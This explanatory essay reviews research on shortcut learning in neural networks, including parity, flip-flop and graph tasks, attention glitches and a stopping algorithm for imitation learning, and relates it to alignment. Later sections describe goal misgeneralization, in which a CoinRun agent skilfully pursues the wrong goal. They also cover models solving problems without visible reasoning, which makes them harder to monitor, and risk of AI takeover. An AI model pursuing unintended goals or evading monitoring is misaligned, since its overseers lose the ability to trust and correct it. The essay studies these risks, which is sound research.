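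A standard two-layer transformer did almost perfectly on random graphs like those in training, but when each graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, it got almost none entirely right. Points in the same chain are at most nine links apart, so the method would have worked. Ye and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. For the simplified transformer, they proved that graphs push training towards the method if all their connected points are close enough for the model to handle. Graphs with more distant connections push it towards a shortcut, which treats two points as connected if both have many links, because this finds some of the connections the method misses. When the researchers removed the graphs with connections that were too distant, both simplified and standard transformers learned the method and did better on unfamiliar graphs.

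A theorem by Yang and colleagues suggests adding examples of each subproblem on its own to the training data. The theorem treats learning as a search for the shortest rule that fits the training examples, so the search can select a shortcut if it is shorter than the intended rule. Once the data include each subproblem on its own, no rule that fits them can be shorter than the best rule that uses only the subproblem, though a shortcut might be equally short.

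### Removing the shift or solving it

One objection to the flip-flop result is that it doesn't show out-of-distribution generalization, because once the training data includes sparse and dense strings, a test on them is in-distribution. Liu and colleagues accept this and describe the approach as removing the need to extrapolate.

The objection is right about what the test measured, but the runs still add to the earlier proof. The proof established only that a transformer can represent a correct solution, while the runs show that ordinary training can find one, or come very close, when the rare strings become common. Including more rare cases is also a good practical solution when people can foresee which ones will matter. It is less useful for shifts that nobody foresees, where a system might do better to abstain.

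Broader training data are also a weak answer to length generalization, because any finite training set has a longest sequence. Data can help beyond the range they cover only if they change the rule the network learns. Zhao and colleagues found that a model could quickly learn a previously unseen transformation when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, but those examples again put the test case in the training data. The graph experiments by Ye and colleagues are better evidence of a changed rule, because a narrower training set improved results on kinds of graph it did not contain. The network's depth still limited how far the rule could reach.

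## What does this imply for the reliability and alignment of AI systems?

Goel describes her aims in terms of trust and reliability. According to Schmidt Sciences, her AI2050 project concerns AI systems that converse and work with people. She wants to understand why these systems fail during conversations and to predict the failures, so that a system can use the warning signs to avoid risky decisions. When Penn announced the fellowship in November 2025, Goel said she wanted a theoretical foundation for "why modern AI systems work, and more importantly, why they fail" (Scheffler, 2025, *Surbhi Goel Named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*). Three months later, in *Surbhi Goel Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellow*, Pappas (2026) quoted her as seeking guarantees that AI systems "remain reliable under novel conditions".

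The parity and flip-flop networks were not reliable under novel conditions. But none of these statements connects shortcuts to misaligned goals, and neither do Goel's Bluesky posts up to November 2025. That connection is an inference from the papers, and Goel is not known to have made it herself.

### Do attention glitches cause hallucinations?

Language models sometimes contradict facts in the prompt, an error known as closed-domain hallucination. Liu and colleagues began their flip-flop study with the example of adding long numbers without written steps. The first digit of the sum can depend on every digit of the input, because a carry can travel the full length of the sum. A model therefore has to store the carry internally, as a flip-flop stores a bit. The models they tried solved many such sums but made sporadic errors.

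Liu and colleagues proposed that attention glitches occur in language models and account for "a non-negligible portion" of their reasoning errors. The hypothesis does not cover false statements about the outside world, which may have other causes.

They left the test to future work because the hypothesis is hard even to state precisely. In the flip-flop task, the network has to retrieve one bit, from the most recent write, and every question has one right answer. In a language model, the stored content may be much richer than a bit, and the rule for selecting it may be different. Nobody knows in advance which part of the network should do the retrieving, or whether to look for the fault in one attention head or in the whole network. Researchers also lack control over the training data, so they can't easily tell a fault in attention from a gap in the data. Inspecting the network's internals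 may not settle the matter either, since even the small flip-flop networks generally did not learn the tidy solutions found in proofs.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) provide the closest later evidence in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They tested small open models with two to three billion parameters. Each prompt assigned a word to one key and then another word to a second key, with filler text after each, and the models had to recall the first word. When they failed, they usually gave another of the possible words, often because they favoured recent text.

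Karim and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read the right answer from the network's final layer. On questions that one model, Qwen2.5-3B, had answered wrong with 256 tokens of filler, the probe found the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right. When the researchers restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, it got 399 right.

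These failures resemble attention glitches in that the model has the right fact in its context and still outputs another one. But the probe read the network's state just before it answered, so information about the right word had already reached that point from the start of the prompt. That suggests the model failed to choose between retrieved values, whereas in the simplest kind of glitch attention never reaches the right value. The model also got all 400 questions wrong, while attention glitches are sporadic. Karim and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism explains failures on natural documents, so the 2023 hypothesis remains plausible and largely untested.

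### Learning the intended rule late

The probe result raises the possibility that a network can contain the information it needs and still rely on something else. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how this can happen during training with statistical shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass.

Each input in their main experiments is a string of bits. One group of bits determines the core feature, which always equals the correct label. A second group determines a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the training examples, so at λ = 0.5 it is no better than guessing. The remaining bits are noise. In one setting the core feature is the parity of ten bits and the spurious feature is the parity of four others. Parity gets much harder to learn with every added bit, so the researchers could control how much easier the spurious feature was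 to learn by changing the number of bits, and how often it was right by changing λ.

In the parity setting, two-layer networks trained on a continuing supply of fresh examples learned the spurious feature first and the core feature later. They eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99, but the spurious feature delayed this, and the delay grew abruptly once λ passed a threshold. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, though even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. When training data was limited, the delay led to worse performance on balanced tests.

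Their analysis attributes the delay to smaller errors, which weaken the signal for learning the core feature. Before training, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, so its average error is 0.5. Suppose it then learns a spurious feature that matches the right answer in 90% of examples (λ = 0.9), and gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer that feature predicts. The error is 0.1 on those examples and 0.9 on the other 10%, which averages 0.18. The signal for learning the core feature falls to 36% of its original strength. In general, it is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), which is about 4% at λ = 0.99. The calculation assumes that one part of the network has fully learned the spurious feature and that the rest still contributes almost nothing.

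The spurious feature often persisted after the network had learned the core one. Largely separate groups of neurons handled the two features. At high λ, the spurious group kept its influence through long further training, but at λ of about 0.6 that influence faded. Until the network predicts the core feature with complete confidence, a correlated feature still slightly improves its predictions, so training favors keeping it.

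This helps explain why last-layer retraining, a repair that takes little compute, works. It retrains only the network's final layer, using balanced data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. The earlier layers already represent the core feature, so the final layer only needs to rely less on the spurious neurons. Qiu and colleagues found the largest gains early in training, when the network had begun to represent the core feature but did not yet rely on it enough.

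The repair leaves the spurious feature in the earlier layers, and balancing the data normally requires knowing what that feature is. Some methods try to avoid this requirement by stopping training early and treating the examples the network gets wrong as the ones where the shortcut fails. Qiu and colleagues showed that these methods can fail when a network learns the spurious feature and the intended one at the same time. This happened when both features were "staircase" functions, which build up from simple terms to complex ones.

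Last-layer retraining probably would not fix a parity network that counts. The networks in *Complexity Matters* learned the core feature because their training data included examples on which the spurious feature failed. But when a network is trained on 40 bits, no example contradicts its table of counts, and there is no evidence that it has also learned a step-by-step rule that it doesn't use.

### Stopping instead of guessing

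When two rules both fit the training data, a system could stop where they disagree. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, turn this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. They study imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions from the training environment, but only recordings of situations from the test environment. For example, a self-driving car might learn from a fleet that records steering and then have to drive in a city for which it has only dashcam footage. The dynamics, meaning how situations change in response to actions, can differ in any way between the two environments.

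The learner produces a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. It has to meet two conditions, for some small tolerance ε:

- Completeness: in the training environment, it stops early in at most a fraction ε of runs.
- Soundness: in the test environment, its average cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost under the same stopping rule by at most ε.

A learner that always stops is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be dangerous.

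The algorithm starts with a fixed class of policies and keeps every policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions. It picks one of these to act and a small set of others as validators. At each step it compares their choices, and it stops the first time any validator disagrees with the acting policy. A learner that held both parity rules, the table of counts and the alternation of odd and even, would stop at the first count where the rules gave different answers, without needing to know which was right.

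Choosing the validators is the hard part, because with too many, some policy will disagree with almost any action, while with too few, the learner may miss when it departs from the expert, whose policy is among the remaining candidates. Goel and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that a small set is enough. If K validators and one rival are drawn at random from the same pool, each of these K + 1 policies has the same chance of being the first to disagree with the acting policy on any given run. The probability that the rival alone disagrees first is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. A result from game theory then gives a way to draw validators that works against every rival in the pool, including the unknown expert.

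For policies without randomness, given n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate in training and the excess cost in the test environment both shrink roughly in proportion to

√(log |Π| / n)

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and the cost is a fraction of the highest possible cost of a run. Four times as many recordings therefore halve both quantities. The number of steps in a run matters only if it changes the highest possible cost or the size of the policy class. A simpler method that treats each step as a separate decision needs more recordings by a factor of the number of steps squared, which is 10,000 for a run of 100 steps.

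The guarantee assumes that the class contains the expert's policy, although Goel and colleagues also prove a weaker version for a class that contains only an approximation. The learner also needs recordings of the expert from the test environment, so the theorem does not cover a shift that nobody has yet observed. The theorem limits unnecessary stopping only in the training environment, so after a drastic change the learner might stop on nearly every run.

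Stopping also has to be safe, and the soundness condition does not cover what happens afterwards, so it would be a poor measure for a car that halts on a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse another version, in which the expert takes over when the learner stops and performance is measured over the whole run, so handing over in a hopeless position still counts against the learner. They also extend the method to policies that choose actions at random, but these need considerably more data, and there is no comparably efficient way to compute their stopping rule. Language models normally sample their output, so they would fall into this harder case.

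*Learning When to Stop* comes closest to Goel's stated aim of letting a system avoid risky decisions. It deals with policies that a learner can compare with one another, but nobody can list all the rules a large language model might have learned from its data.

### Wrong answers and wrong goals

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes alignment research as work on how to build AI that follows human intent and remains under human control. A system can be very competent and still fail to do this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that keep their abilities under a distribution shift but pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose levels all ended with a coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles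 skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the designers reward exactly what they want. The CoinRun agent received its reward for getting the coin, but going to the right earned the same reward in every training level.

Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning share this ambiguity. The training data fit two rules, the system learns one of them, and it becomes clear which only when the data shift. Both also depend on what the training data cover. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that training for the highest average reward can produce a wrong goal when situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare, because failing in them barely lowers the average. Rare strings caused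 the same difficulty for the flip-flop networks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising an agent's largest regret across situations, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. In their grid-world experiments, methods that sought out high-regret situations resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on random levels, though not always completely.

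The analogy does not extend to competence. Given an unfamiliar count, a parity network outputs a wrong bit, and the error serves no other aim. The CoinRun agent kept its skills after the shift but used them to go to the wrong place. The parity experiments offer no evidence about how a system comes to have a goal, let alone a harmful one.

Recurrence fixed parity because the LSTM's architecture favours a rule that works at any length. But a recurrent agent in CoinRun would receive the same ambiguous rewards as any other agent, and updating its state step by step would not favour coins over the right-hand wall. Stopping might carry over better, because a learner could halt where the two goals called for different actions if both were among its candidates. However, the theorem by Goel and colleagues concerns copying an expert, not learning from rewards.

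Goel's work gives some support to the idea that misaligned goals are the easy solution and aligned ones the hard solution. A project funded by the AI Security Institute, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will examine whether a more predictable training method can steer models towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". *Complexity Matters* offers some support for the idea because its networks learned the easier parity first and retained it. The automata results offer less, because simplicity there depends on the measure used. The counting network needs fewer layers than a step-by-step solution but has more to learn.

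*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which Goel co-wrote, examines when a user can get the benefits of one perfectly aligned model by interacting with several models that are misaligned in different ways.

### Frontier models in 2026

The strongest models of 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is a serious objection to any claim that shortcuts prevent AI systems from carrying out long chains of reasoning. A model that can write and run a program does not need to track the parity of a million bits in its layers. Written reasoning and files help these models in much the same way that scratchpads and memory tools helped small networks, and software tests catch many of the remaining mistakes. Frontier models are also trained on far broader data than those small networks were.

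The old failures could still matter in the work a model does between one written step and the next. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This unwritten work has to rely more on computation inside the layers, where the theory of shortcuts applies most directly. But success on hard problems does not show whether a model used a shortcut or learned a sound method that it has enough layers to carry out. To test this, researchers would have to vary the length and statistics of problems while preventing the model from writing out its steps, as the small-scale studies did.

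Greater competence does much less to address the worry about goals. Goal misgeneralization occurs in systems that perform well in new conditions, so a model that can finish a day's work unaided still might not do what its designers intended when another goal, equally consistent with its training, calls for something else.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the second of the 2022 papers, discussed it with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and expects most problems to become visible early enough for researchers to work on them. But he sees some risk from generalization when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. Wiblin challenged the case for optimism, and they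 also discussed why success in aligning current systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. Tests at one level of capability may not show how a system will behave at the next, just as tests at the training length did not show how the parity networks would behave at other lengths.
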